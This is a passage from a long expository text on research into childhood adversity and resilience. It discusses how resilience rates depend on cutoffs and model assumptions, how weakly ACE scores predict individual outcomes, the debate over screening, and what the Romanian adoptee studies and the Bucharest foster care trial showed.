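In reality, failures in different domains tend to occur in the same people. Someone who drinks heavily is more likely to lose a job, and someone without a job is more likely to become homeless. A single cause, such as poor self-control, can lead to failure in school, work and conduct. Arrests and admitted violence partly measure the same behaviour. More people therefore have no failures than if the domains were independent. In the first population, the share who succeed in all eight domains would rise above 17%, and would reach 80% if everyone either succeeded in everything or failed in everything.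 The true effect of a strict criterion is usually smaller than in the table, but it does not disappear.

### Letting a statistical model decide

Researchers can avoid choosing a cutoff for resilience by having a statistical model sort people into groups. *Profiles of Resilience among Children Exposed to Non-Maltreatment Adverse Childhood Experiences* used this method with children who had faced adversity other than maltreatment in kindergarten. It found four groups, and the largest, with 51% of the children, was doing well across a wide range of measures. The paper cites a similar study in which 47% of young people who had left foster care were faring reasonably well in education, work, civic life and relationships.

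These figures are more encouraging than 22% but not directly comparable with it. The model groups people with similar scores, and researchers then decide which group to call resilient. Members of that group may be doing well only in comparison with the rest of the sample.

A growth mixture model applies the same idea to measurements repeated over time. It treats the sample as a mix of a few hidden groups, each with its own average path, and estimates the paths and the share of people on each. *Domain-specific and multidomain resilience among parentally bereaved youth*, which covers five areas of young people's lives, calls this approach an important advance in the field. The psychologist George Bonanno and his colleagues have used such models to argue that resilience is the most common response to bereavement and other potentially traumatic events. Bonanno and Diminich (2013) trace the idea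 to the early studies of children, which they credit with documenting large numbers who grew into capable adults.

Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar challenged this conclusion in 2016, arguing that the large resilient share depended on settings that researchers choose before running the model. One common setting requires people in every group to vary around their group's average path by the same amount. Suppose many widows in a sample remain about as satisfied with life as before, while the satisfaction of the rest changes in widely different ways. Requiring the same spread in every group makes the steady group wide enough to include women whose satisfaction fell moderately. If researchers let the spreads differ, the steady group can narrow to women whose satisfaction stayed about the same, and the resilient share falls.

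Infurna and Luthar are right that a percentage from such a model depends on its assumptions, much as McGloin and Widom's depends on their cutoff for resilience. Researchers should report how much the percentage changes when they change those assumptions. The dispute matters less for the question of poor rearing, because it mainly concerned adults who had lost a spouse, divorced or lost a job. Most of them had grown up before these events and could draw on abilities and relationships they had already formed, whereas an abused child has to form them while the abuse is going on.

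The groups researchers study also influence how common they expect resilience to be. In a panel discussion published as *Resilience definitions, theory, and challenges*, Masten agreed with Bonanno that the kind of research they did had shaped their views. Her views came from studying ordinary schoolchildren, homeless families and young survivors of war.

### Common in the species, scarce where children need them

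People often conflate two claims in Masten's thesis. The first is that resilience depends on normal human systems, so children need no special gift to recover. The second is that these systems work properly in most badly treated children, who will therefore turn out well. The Minneapolis results support the first claim but do not establish the second. The 22% resilience rate in Widom's cohort is evidence against the second, at least by a demanding standard.

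A calculation with invented numbers shows how both findings can hold. Suppose 80% of children with a competent caregiver and a healthy brain do well, compared with 10% of children without them. If nine children in ten have both, 73% of all children will do well. If only two in ten maltreated children have both, 24% of maltreated children will do well.

Masten states in her slides that resilience becomes less common as risk rises, and that in some situations no child can flourish. Her team saw the same pattern among children living in shelters for homeless families. All of them had lost their homes, yet those with few other risk factors often behaved much better than those with many. Masten and Powell point out that a low-risk child in a shelter usually also has an advantage, such as a more effective parent. In her 2001 essay, Masten concluded that programmes for children at risk should concentrate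 on protecting these basic systems and restoring them where they have broken down.

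## The Adverse Childhood Experiences study and the limits of prediction

The best-known survey of childhood adversity relied on adults' memories, whereas Widom identified maltreated children from court records. In 1995, the physician Vincent Felitti of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health plan, and Robert Anda of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began asking patients in San Diego what had happened to them as children. Felitti, Anda and colleagues (1998) reported in *Relationship of Childhood Abuse and Household Dysfunction* that adults who remembered more kinds of childhood adversity had more disease and behaved in riskier ways. They called these kinds of adversity "adverse childhood experiences", or ACEs.

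### The San Diego survey

Kaiser's clinic in San Diego gave standard medical examinations to more than 45,000 adults a year. The team mailed a questionnaire to 13,494 of them in the week after their visit, and 9,508 replied. The analysis covers the 8,056 who gave complete answers. Their average age was 56, so most were recalling events from about forty years earlier. About 79% were white and 43% had finished college.

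The 17 questions about childhood fell into seven categories. Three covered psychological, physical and sexual abuse. The other four covered violence against the mother and living with someone who abused alcohol or drugs, was mentally ill or suicidal, or went to prison. One "yes" scored the point for a category, so a woman molested once by an adult got the same score as a woman raped for years by a relative. *Latent Classes of Adverse Childhood Experiences (ACEs) and Adult Substance-use Problems* (Herberholz, Wolchok and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers later added emotional neglect, physical neglect and parental separation or divorce. The ACE score in common use today includes these additions and runs from 0 to 10.

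Slightly more than half of the San Diego patients had at least one ACE, and 6% had four or more. The categories clustered, and whichever one a patient reported, there was at least a 65% chance that they also reported another.

The table compares patients who had ACEs with those who had none. The percentages are adjusted for age, and the odds ratios for age, sex, race and education.

| Outcome | Rate with no ACEs | Rate with 4 or more | Odds ratio, 1 ACE | 2 ACEs | 3 ACEs | 4 or more |
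|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever attempted suicide | 1.2% | 18.3% | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| Ever injected drugs | 0.3% | 3.4% | 1.3 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| Considers self an alcoholic | 2.9% | 16.1% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Depressed mood in past year | 14.2% | 50.7% | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| Chronic bronchitis or emphysema | 2.8% | 8.7% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 3.7% | 5.6% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
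| Diabetes | 4.3% | 5.8% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two groups' risks when an outcome is rare, but larger than that ratio when the outcome is common. For example, depressed mood was about 3.6 times as frequent among people with four or more ACEs as among people with none, but the odds ratio was 4.6.

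The odds of a suicide attempt rose with each step up in the ACE score, a clear dose-response relation. The pattern for heart disease was less regular, since people with one or two ACEs had no more of it than people with none, and only those with four or more clearly had a higher rate. The trend was still statistically significant for heart disease, as it was for cancer and chronic lung disease, but not for stroke or diabetes.

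Felitti and colleagues suggested that habits link childhood adversity to adult disease. For example, an anxious teenager may keep smoking because it calms her, then develop emphysema decades later.

Even for suicide attempts, where the gradient was steepest, about 82% of patients with four or more ACEs had never attempted suicide. This group was also small, and the percentages imply that it contained only about a third of the patients who had ever made an attempt. A doctor who looked for such patients only among those with high scores would have missed most of them.

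### Predicting which children will have problems

*Population vs Individual Prediction of Poor Health* (Baldwin, Caspi and colleagues, 2021) tested how well ACE scores predict the health of individuals. It first used the E-Risk study, which follows 2,232 British twins. Researchers recorded nine kinds of adversity during home visits when the twins were between 5 and 12, so the scores did not depend on adults' memories. At 18 the twins answered questions in private about depression, anxiety, self-harm, suicide attempts, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and dependence on alcohol or drugs.

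On average, each additional ACE was associated with a 14% higher risk of having at least one of these problems. Of the 259 children with four or more ACEs, 146 (56%) had a problem at 18, but the other 44% did not. Even among the 659 children with no recorded ACEs, 216 (33%) had a problem at that age.

Suppose a clinic had used the ACE scores at age 12 to predict problems at 18, expecting a problem in every child with four or more ACEs and none in children without ACEs.

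| | Problem at 18 | No problem at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more ACEs (clinic predicts a problem) | 146 | 113 false positives |
| No ACEs (clinic predicts no problem) | 216 false negatives | 443 |

The clinic is correct for 589 of these 918 children, or 64%. If it ignored the scores and predicted that no child would have a problem, it would be correct for 61% of them.

This comparison makes the score look like a better predictor than it is, because it leaves out the 1,091 children with one, two or three ACEs. Clinics usually treat only patients with four or more ACEs as high-risk, so they would have missed every child in this middle group who went on to have a problem. If the rate of problems in the middle group was between 33% and 56%, this cutoff would have identified only 15% to 20% of the 18-year-olds with problems.

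A single cutoff also ignores the difference between four ACEs and eight. Researchers therefore use the AUC, or "area under the curve", which takes every possible cutoff into account. The curve plots the share of people with a problem that each cutoff catches against the share of people without it that the cutoff wrongly flags. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the problem has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting a tie as half. A score that predicts no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1.

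In E-Risk, the AUC for mental health problems was 0.58. If one of two young people had a problem, choosing the one with the higher ACE score would be right 58 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Baldwin and colleagues graded an AUC of at least 0.7 as fair and at least 0.8 as good. The AUC was highest for drug dependence, at 0.66, and lowest for anxiety, at 0.56. For physical health problems it was 0.60.

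The score predicts individual outcomes only weakly, despite an average difference as large as 56% against 33%, because few children have high scores and mental health problems are common among those with low scores. It would predict individual outcomes well only if nearly all the heavily exposed children had problems and hardly any of the others did.

The team then repeated the analysis in an older group. The Dunedin study follows 1,037 people born in one New Zealand city in 1972 and 1973, and its researchers had recorded adversity from ages 3 to 15. Each additional ACE was associated with a 17% higher risk of a mental health problem and a 4% higher risk of a physical one by age 45. The AUCs were 0.58 and 0.57, respectively. Even these AUCs are probably slightly too high, because the team fitted and tested its models on the same people.

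### The Canadian study and the case for screening

Like other counts of risk factors, the ACE score weights every item equally, so a list restricted to violence and sexual abuse might predict better. Johnson, Parker and Wade (2026) tested such a list in *Predicting Mental Health Risk from Early-Life Adversity*, using data from 7,608 adults in a 2022 Canadian national survey. They counted six experiences before age 16: seeing adults at home hit each other, three levels of physical abuse and two kinds of sexual abuse. The AUC ranged from 0.62 for anxiety disorders to 0.67 for suicidality (suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts). These results are somewhat better than those in Britain, but the Canadians reported their childhoods and current problems in the same survey, so the study did not test how well the list predicts future problems.

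Adults with four or more of these experiences had nearly eight times the odds of suicidality in the past year compared with adults who had none. Even so, the cutoff was of little use for finding suicidal people. In a population of 10,000 like the one surveyed, about 360 people would be suicidal. About 700 people would have four or more of the experiences, and 80 of them would be suicidal. The cutoff would therefore flag 620 people who were not suicidal and miss 280 who were. Lowering it to one experience would identify about three quarters of the 360, but would also flag nearly half of the population.

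A low score barely helps to rule out suicidality, since 97% of the people below the cutoff were not suicidal, compared with 96% of the whole sample. Johnson and colleagues nonetheless suggest, based on the 97% figure, that a low score may at least help to rule problems out.

Poor prediction matters in practice because many doctors already use the score. *Perinatal interventions for parents with exposure to adverse childhood experiences*, a 2026 review, reports that California's screening initiative produced more than 3.6 million screenings between 2020 and March 2024. Supporters hope screening will uncover abuse early enough to stop it and get children help before they fall ill. *Barriers and facilitators to behavioral health follow-up in children* cites evidence that screening identifies adversity that would otherwise be missed, and that it may lead to more referrals.

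Meehan, Lewis and Danese (2026), in *Debate*, argue against screening in its current form. Meehan and Danese had also worked on the E-Risk and Dunedin analysis. They object that screening predicts poorly, that the cutoff of four was an ad hoc choice in the original study, and that no proven treatment follows from a high score. A child who suffered emotional, physical and sexual abuse and physical neglect scores four, but so does a child whose parents divorced and who grew up with mental illness, addiction and imprisonment in the family. These children are likely to need different help. Meehan and colleagues also cite research in which screening produced too many false positives among Black teenage boys and too many false negatives among Hispanic girls.

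In a companion article, Minnis (2026) also rejects a screening programme, but recommends routine health checks for all children, with doctors, schools and social workers sharing responsibility. The American College of Preventive Medicine supports measuring ACEs in whole populations but not in individual patients. Its position statement, *Recommendations for Population-Based Applications of the Adverse Childhood Experiences Study* (Sherin, Stillerman and colleagues, 2022), quotes Anda's own warning that the score does not predict outcomes for individuals.

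The critics are right that the score predicts poorly, but doctors still have a good reason to ask about abuse. A doctor who learns that someone is beating a child should act whether or not the child would have become depressed. For this purpose, the answer to the question about abuse matters much more than the total score.

### Records and memories

The San Diego gradient partly depends on who reports adversity when researchers ask. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* (Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues, 2019) pooled 16 studies that had both evidence of maltreatment gathered in childhood and later accounts from the same people. The childhood evidence came from official records, parents, teachers and sometimes the children themselves. On average, 52% of the people with childhood evidence of maltreatment did not report it later. Among people who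 reported maltreatment later, 56% had no matching evidence from childhood.

These averages imply that for every 100 people with childhood evidence of maltreatment, there will be about 109 who report it later, and only 48 people will be in both groups. Kappa, the usual measure of such agreement, was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means two sources agree no more than they would by chance and 1 means they agree perfectly.

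Official records, like those Widom used, miss abuse that never reached the authorities, and adults' own accounts miss some because people are ashamed to talk about it or were too young to remember it. The two sources agree better on clearer events. In the Dunedin study, kappa was 0.83 for separation from a parent. Careful interviews may also improve agreement. *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited* (Nivison, Filetti and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.56 for abuse in a Minnesota study that used in-depth interviews about people's early relationships.

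Memory errors could bias the San Diego results in either direction. Felitti and colleagues argued that people tend to leave out abuse, which would make the true relation with disease stronger than the one they found. But depressed people may remember their childhoods as worse than they were, which would make the true relation weaker.

The Dunedin study had childhood records of ACEs and also asked the same people at 38 which ones they remembered. Each additional ACE in the records was associated with a 17% higher risk of a mental health problem at 45, and each additional remembered ACE with a 23% higher risk. The difference between these figures is small enough to be chance. Risk rises with the number of ACEs even when researchers use only the childhood records, so faulty memory cannot explain the whole association.

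### Genes and family background

Childhood records do not rule out confounding by poverty or by the genes that parents pass on. The ACE score is especially prone to genetic confounding because some of its categories describe the parents' disorders. A child with an alcoholic father scores a point for him and may also inherit a tendency to drink heavily. Alcoholism runs in families, which probably explains some of the odds ratio of 7.4 for alcoholism.

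*Childhood maltreatment and mental health problems* (Baldwin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 34 studies designed to separate the effect of maltreatment from other influences. The studies covered 54,646 people and used several quasi-experimental designs, which are meant to come closer to a randomized trial.

Twin studies are the clearest example. Identical twins have essentially the same genes and usually grow up in the same home. If one twin was maltreated more than the other and has worse mental health, neither their genes nor their shared background can explain the difference. Comparisons of ordinary siblings work the same way but control for less, because siblings share only part of their genetic variation. Adoption studies look at children who did not inherit their genes from the parents raising them. Other designs follow the same child as the maltreatment changes, or use matched comparisons.

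The review measured differences with Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary. Before the quasi-experimental adjustments, d was 0.56. If symptoms follow a bell curve in both groups, the average maltreated person had worse symptoms than about 71% of people who had not been maltreated. After the adjustments, d fell by 45% to 0.31, which lowers that figure to 62%. In the 20 studies that reported results both before and after adjustment, d fell by more than half, to 0.26.

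The remaining effect was similar across the main designs, including comparisons between identical twins. This makes it more credible, because the designs have different weaknesses. The adoption design contributes little to this result, since only one of the 34 studies used it.

The true effect could still be smaller, because nearly all the twin and sibling studies relied on people's own accounts of their childhoods, and a depressed twin may remember more maltreatment than a healthy one. It could also be larger, because comparing siblings leaves out any harm that both of them suffered, and a child who escapes the beatings still grows up in the home where they happen.

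The evidence suggests that maltreatment causes roughly half of the average difference in mental health between people who were maltreated and people who were not. The review did not cover physical illness, so it cannot show how much of the relation between ACEs and heart or lung disease is causal.

### What weak prediction means for resilience

The low AUC shows that children with the same ACE score turn out very differently, but it does not show that adversity is harmless. If the 259 most heavily exposed E-Risk children had developed problems at the same rate as the children with no ACEs, about 85 of them would have had a problem at 18. In fact 146 did, or 61 more. If adversity caused only half of these extra cases, in line with the estimate for maltreatment, it would still have harmed about 30 of the 259, or more than one in nine. A drug that caused mental health problems in one user in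 nine would alarm regulators, even if nobody could predict which users it would affect.

The low AUC also does not show that upbringing has little influence on how children develop, because the ACE score is a crude measure of upbringing. Meehan and colleagues point out that it does not record how severe an experience was, how long it lasted or how old the child was, and that the usual lists often leave out bullying, poverty and neighbourhood violence. A better measure might explain some of the differences between children with the same score. Other differences may arise by chance or because some children are more sensitive to their surroundings.

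Many of the 113 heavily exposed children without a mental health problem were probably in poor physical health and would not count as resilient by a broader criterion. Of the 259 heavily exposed children, 202 had at least one problem from a list that included obesity, asthma, poor sleep and smoking, so at most 57, or 22%, could have been free of both mental and physical problems.

The ACE score does not record support, so some of the 113 may have had an adult they could rely on, like the resilient children on Kauai. The 113 show that children can reach 18 without a mental health problem after several kinds of adversity. To find out whether children can do so with hardly any support, researchers need to study children known to have had almost none.

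## Romanian orphanage children and the Bucharest foster care trial

Few children have had as little care as those in Romania's state institutions in the 1980s. To enlarge the workforce, Nicolae Ceaușescu's communist government banned abortion and contraception, encouraged women to have at least four or five children, and taxed those who did not. Many families could not afford to raise these children and left them to the state. *Designing research to study the effects of institutionalization* (Zeanah, Nelson and colleagues, 2003) reports that institutions held more than 170,000 children when the regime fell in 1989. One centre housed 900 children under three.

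The children had too little food, very poor hygiene and hardly any individual attention. By some estimates, 40% of residents died each winter. Television reports in 1990 shocked viewers abroad, and families in Western Europe and North America began to adopt the children.

These adoptions gave researchers a natural experiment, because the deprivation was extreme, began almost at birth and ended on a known date. Many maltreated children stay in the home where they were maltreated, so it is hard to separate the effects of their early years from those of what came later.

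### The English and Romanian Adoptees study

Michael Rutter set up a study of 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania between 1990 and 1992. The oldest arrived at 43 months. The comparison group was 52 children born in Britain and adopted there before they were six months old, which helps separate the effects of deprivation from those of adoption. Most of the Romanian children had entered an institution within weeks of birth. According to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*, they were therefore unlikely to be there because of a visible disability.

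Most of the children were severely delayed when they reached Britain. Their adoptive families were mostly well-off and stable, and only one adoption broke down before the child turned 18. If good care could undo the effects of early deprivation, these children had an excellent chance of recovering.

The team assessed the children at 6, 11 and 15, and again between 22 and 25. Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, divided the Romanian adoptees into 67 who had spent less than six months in an institution and 98 who had spent longer. Those with less than six months had few problems at most ages and looked much like the British adoptees. Among those with more than six months, three kinds of problem were unusually common at age six and remained so in adulthood:

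- inattention and overactivity
- disinhibited social engagement, which means being too friendly with strangers and unaware of social boundaries
- autistic features, such as difficulty in communicating and repetitive behaviour

The team called 26 children "quasi-autistic" because their autistic features were so marked. Unlike most autistic children, they were often very ready to approach people. Their symptoms seemed to be easing in childhood but proved persistent.

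The young adults also differed in education, work and their need for mental health services.

| | British adoptees | Romanian adoptees, under 6 months | Romanian adoptees, over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed as young adults | 14% | 10% | 36% |
| No qualification above GCSE, the exams taken at 16 | 19% | 33% | 40% |
| Used mental health services before age 11 | 6% | 14% | 22% |
| Used them at 11–14 | 9% | 15% | 31% |
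| Used them at 15–23 | 10% | 23% | 43% |

None of the differences between the British adoptees and the Romanians with under six months of deprivation is statistically significant, but the Romanians did worse on four of the five measures. With only 39 British adoptees and 50 of these Romanians still taking part as adults, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The under-six-months group also includes 21 children who came straight from their own homes and had never lived in an institution. The results are good evidence that children usually recover from a few months of severe deprivation, but do not show that those months are harmless.

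### Problems that faded and problems that came late

The children with more than six months of deprivation were much more likely than the British adoptees to have an IQ below 80 at ages 6 and 11, but not by their early twenties. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that the human brain remains able to recover over many years.

The adoptees may have recovered less than the fall in impairment suggests. Most of that fall came between age 15 and young adulthood, when the researchers also switched from a four-part IQ test to a two-part one. Someone whose score rises from 78 to 82 also stops counting as impaired despite improving little. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?*, a review, describes brain scans of adult adoptees in which structural differences partly explained both lower IQ and more symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder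 (ADHD). The adoptees probably made large gains but did not catch up entirely.

Emotional problems followed the opposite course. At age six they were no more common among the long-deprived children than among the other groups, but by young adulthood they were three to four times as common. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* suggests that the children's early problems made it harder to find work and keep friends as they grew up, which led to the depression and anxiety. If so, help with jobs and friendships might prevent some of it, even in people whose attention or social problems persist.

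Of the 72 long-deprived adoptees who took part as young adults, 15 (21%) had been free of problems at every assessment, 18 had at least one problem every time, and 39 had problems at some ages but not others. The 21% is close to the 22% that McGloin and Widom found among maltreated Americans, but the two studies used different criteria. The Romanian criterion was strict in that a single problem at age six was enough to exclude someone. It may still have been too lenient about depression and anxiety, because Sonuga-Barke and colleagues also describe these 15 people as having no "core problem", which leaves open whether some of them had either condition.

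The persistent problems could still improve somewhat. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) found that children who had received psychological therapy or special educational support by age 11 improved more by adulthood in attention, autistic symptoms, social disinhibition and IQ, but their adult mental health was no better.

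This may be because the help worked, but the children who received it also tended to have worse symptoms at 11. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when researchers measure them again, so these children might have improved anyway. One of the study's results supports this second explanation. Children with more family troubles and bullying also improved more in attention and autistic symptoms, at least before the researchers adjusted for other influences, and bullying is unlikely to have helped them. The researchers say that the study cannot establish cause.

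### Who gets adopted

Children who leave an institution early may differ from those who stay. In a study that began in London in the late 1960s, Barbara Tizard and her colleagues followed children from residential nurseries. Those who were adopted between the ages of two and four did best on almost every measure, and those who stayed in the nurseries did worst. But as Zeanah and colleagues point out, the children were not randomly assigned to adoption. If adoptive parents tended to choose bright, responsive toddlers, those toddlers might have done better wherever they lived.

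Selection is less of a worry with the Romanian adoptees, because the fall of the regime largely determined when they could leave. A child born in 1987 had to wait longer than one born in 1990, however promising he was. The long-deprived group had more babies of low birthweight (33% compared with 22%), but that difference could be due to chance, and adjusting for it did not change the results. The team also found no differences in a few genes linked to developmental problems, although testing so few genes could not rule out genetic differences in general. The high death rate may have left the long-stay group with hardier children, in which case the study would underestimate the harm.

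Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the large gap between the two Romanian groups. Only a randomized trial could rule it out, however, and such a trial would require more children in need of families than there were families to take them.

### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

In 2001, Charles Zeanah, Charles Nelson and Nathan Fox began what remains the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. The team screened 187 young children in six Bucharest institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes or signs of fetal alcohol syndrome. The other 136 had been abandoned at birth or soon after. They were 6 to 31 months old, with an average age of about 21 months.

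The researchers drew the children's names from a hat, keeping siblings together. They assigned 68 to foster care and 68 to care as usual, which at first meant staying in the institution. They also recruited 72 children of similar age who had always lived with their families.

Foster care was so scarce in Bucharest that the team had to create its own network. The team selected 56 families, paid the foster parents a salary and encouraged them to commit emotionally to the child. Social workers supported the families and consulted regularly with American clinicians. The trial therefore tested unusually good foster care.

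The design raised an ethical problem, since the researchers expected that institutions would harm the children they left there. Their main defence was that the trial created foster places that would not otherwise have existed and took none away. They also adopted several safeguards:

- Local child protection commissions, the investigators' three universities and an ethics committee with members from Bucharest University and government departments approved the study.
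- The children's legal guardians gave consent. From the age of eight, the children also had to agree.
- Romanian authorities made all decisions about placements after the draw, and the researchers did not keep any child in an institution for the sake of the study.
- The Romanian government took over support for the foster families when the trial ended, at 54 months of age.

Under these rules, the draw left no child worse off than they would have been without the study. The rules could not make the draw fair to the children who lost it, but any way of allocating 68 places among 136 children would have left half of them without one.

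### What foster care changed

King and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, combined 7,088 measurements taken when the children were between 30 months and 18 years old. They compared the children by their original random assignment, regardless of where they later lived. The table gives the average advantage of the foster care group in standard deviations. For symptoms, a positive number means the foster care group had fewer.

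| Outcome | Advantage of foster care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive attachment disorder | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Disinhibited social engagement | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Brain electrical activity | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
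| ADHD symptoms | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.24 |

Children with reactive attachment disorder rarely turn to an adult for comfort, even when they are upset. Foster care reduced this disorder more than any other problem, which makes sense because these children had had no particular adult to turn to. Although the programme aimed to improve relationships rather than intelligence, it also led to an advantage in IQ, equivalent to about six points if scores in the sample varied as much as they do in the general population.

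Biased reporting also can't easily explain the IQ result, because the children were tested directly. It could exaggerate the effect on symptoms, since foster parents may describe a child more kindly than institution staff do.

Foster care made little or no difference to ADHD symptoms, which also persisted in the British study. Together, these results are good evidence that families have difficulty repairing attention problems after early deprivation. Foster care did reduce disinhibited behaviour in Bucharest, though such behaviour remained common among the long-deprived adoptees in Britain. These two findings are compatible, since a family can reduce a problem without bringing it down to the usual level.

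For most outcomes, the advantage of foster care was already present at 30 months and hardly changed with age. The exceptions were aggression and rule-breaking, which foster care barely affected in early childhood but reduced in adolescence.

The children in foster care did not catch up with those who had always lived in families, and their cognitive scores were still lower in the preschool years. According to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*, the foster care group was less irritable at 16 than the usual-care group, but adolescents who had ever lived in an institution were more irritable than those who never had.

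In the latest follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (2026), Mens, Jopling and colleagues examined 139 participants at about age 22. They expected the foster care group to be in better physical health than the usual-care group, but it had a higher average body mass index and larger waists. One or two such differences could arise by chance with a dozen measures and small groups, but earlier follow-ups had also found faster weight gain after foster placement, so this difference is probably real. Children who grow rapidly after deprivation may go on gaining weight once they have caught up.

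### Moves between homes

The two groups became less distinct as the children grew up. Romania was closing its institutions, and all but 13 of the usual-care children had moved to some kind of family by age 18. Many foster placements also broke down, and by the last assessment in adolescence, 37 of the 65 foster-care children who had taken part in follow-ups no longer lived with their original foster family. According to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, the children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution by about age 12.

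King and colleagues kept every child in her randomly assigned group, so these moves did not spoil the randomization. But by adolescence the trial was mostly comparing children who had entered good foster care early with children who had entered family care later. The difference between growing up in a family and growing up entirely in an institution is therefore probably larger than the figures in the table.

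Adolescents who were still with their original foster family had fewer psychiatric symptoms than those who had moved, and scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on the combined measure of IQ, growth and brain activity. The two groups had looked similar before the trial, which suggests that moving did some harm. But the researchers did not assign children to stable homes at random, and foster parents may have been more likely to give up on a child whose behaviour was getting worse. Earlier work on the trial also linked the quality of early care to competent functioning that lasted from middle childhood into adolescence, but has the same limitation.

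### Timing or duration

Researchers disagree about whether early deprivation is especially harmful because of when it happens or how long it lasts. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* defines a sensitive period as a stage when experience has unusually strong and lasting effects. A child who misses the necessary experience during a critical period permanently loses some ability.

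In the British study, the risk of problems jumped between 6 and 12 months of deprivation. Nearly all of the institutionalized children had entered soon after birth, so their age when they left was about the same as the time they had spent there. The jump could therefore mean that there is a sensitive period in the second half of the first year, or that children can withstand about six months of such conditions at any age.

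The Bucharest trial has the same limitation. Within the foster care group, children placed earlier had higher IQs, but they had also spent less time in an institution, and their age at leaving was not assigned at random. For IQ, growth and brain activity combined, early placement had a clear advantage when the children were three and a half, but by age 16 the advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. This is evidence against a sharp deadline between 6 and 33 months, the ages at which the children entered foster care. It provides little evidence about children who leave an institution earlier or later than that. In the British study, Romanian adoptees who had spent less than six months in an institution mostly seemed to escape lasting harm.

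To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare children who spent equally long in an institution but entered at different ages. If the harm depends on duration rather than age, a year of severe neglect at age seven could be as damaging as a year in infancy. Under either explanation, a baby already in an institution should be placed with a family quickly.

The partial recovery of IQ is evidence against a critical period for general intelligence in the first two years. The persistent problems with attention and social behaviour may reflect a critical period for those abilities, but they could also have persisted because later help was too weak or of the wrong kind.

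### Deprivation and abuse

The Romanian infants were mainly neglected, going without the food, conversation, play and consistent caregiver that children need. A child abused by a violent father may have all of these and still live in fear. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues therefore leave open whether their findings apply to abuse or other trauma.

The Romanian findings are more relevant to severe neglect, but the adoptees had gone hungry as well as lacking affection, and the British study could not separate the effects of the two. Children in institutions elsewhere that met their physical needs have had similar problems, which suggests that hunger was not the only cause. Even severe neglect at home may also be less complete than neglect in these institutions, because a sibling or neighbour may pay attention to the child.

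For the adoptees, unlike many abused children, adversity ended completely when they joined supportive families in another country. A child who remains with an abusive parent has to cope with new damage as well as the damage already done, so the adoptees' recovery rate may overstate her chances of recovery.

### What recovery required

The Romanian adoptees are Masten's main example of normalization, though she notes that problems lingered for a number of those who had stayed in the orphanages longest. They are weaker evidence that children develop well whatever their upbringing, because they recovered in families that supported them for some twenty years. By age 11, almost half had also received special educational support and more than a quarter had received psychological therapy. Even the 15 who were free of problems throughout grew up in such families after they left Romania. They show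 that some children can withstand more than six months of extreme deprivation, but not that a child can do without care altogether.

The usual-care children in Bucharest provide a harder test of whether development corrects itself once conditions improve. Most of them also reached a family eventually, so if it did, they should gradually have caught up with the children who left institutions earlier. For most outcomes, the gap hardly narrowed up to age 18. The delay may not be the only reason, since some of their later homes may have been worse than the trial's foster homes. But joining a family later, under the conditions Romania could ordinarily offer, was not enough to close the gap.

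These results concern intelligence, attachment and mental health much more than values. Parents in Britain reported more conduct problems among the long-deprived young adults than among the other adoptees, but the young adults' own reports showed no such difference. Neither set of reports measures whether someone cares about other people. The Bucharest team's separate work on callous-unemotional traits, such as lack of guilt, addresses that question more directly.

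## One caring adult, and the trials of mentoring

Writers on resilience often say the field's most consistent finding is that children who overcome adversity had at least one stable adult who accepted them. The claim draws heavily on Werner's Kauai study, which reported that every resilient child had such a person, whatever the child's temperament, looks or intelligence. If it was not a parent, it was usually a grandparent or a favourite aunt or uncle. Werner concluded that other people could fill the role when a parent could not, including teachers, neighbours and volunteers from Big Brothers Big Sisters, an American mentoring charity. Many mentoring programmes aim to give a caring adult to children who lack one.

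Werner's 1993 article does not report how many of the 129 high-risk children who developed serious problems had a caring adult. Without that number, nobody can tell how much difference the adult made. In the invented example below, 36 of 100 high-risk children are resilient, as on Kauai, and all 36 had a caring adult. The two rows differ only in how many of the 64 troubled children also had a caring adult.

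| Troubled children with a caring adult | All children with a caring adult | Share of these who were resilient | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 64 | 46 | 78% | 0.92 |
| 54 of 64 | 90 | 40% | 0.58 |

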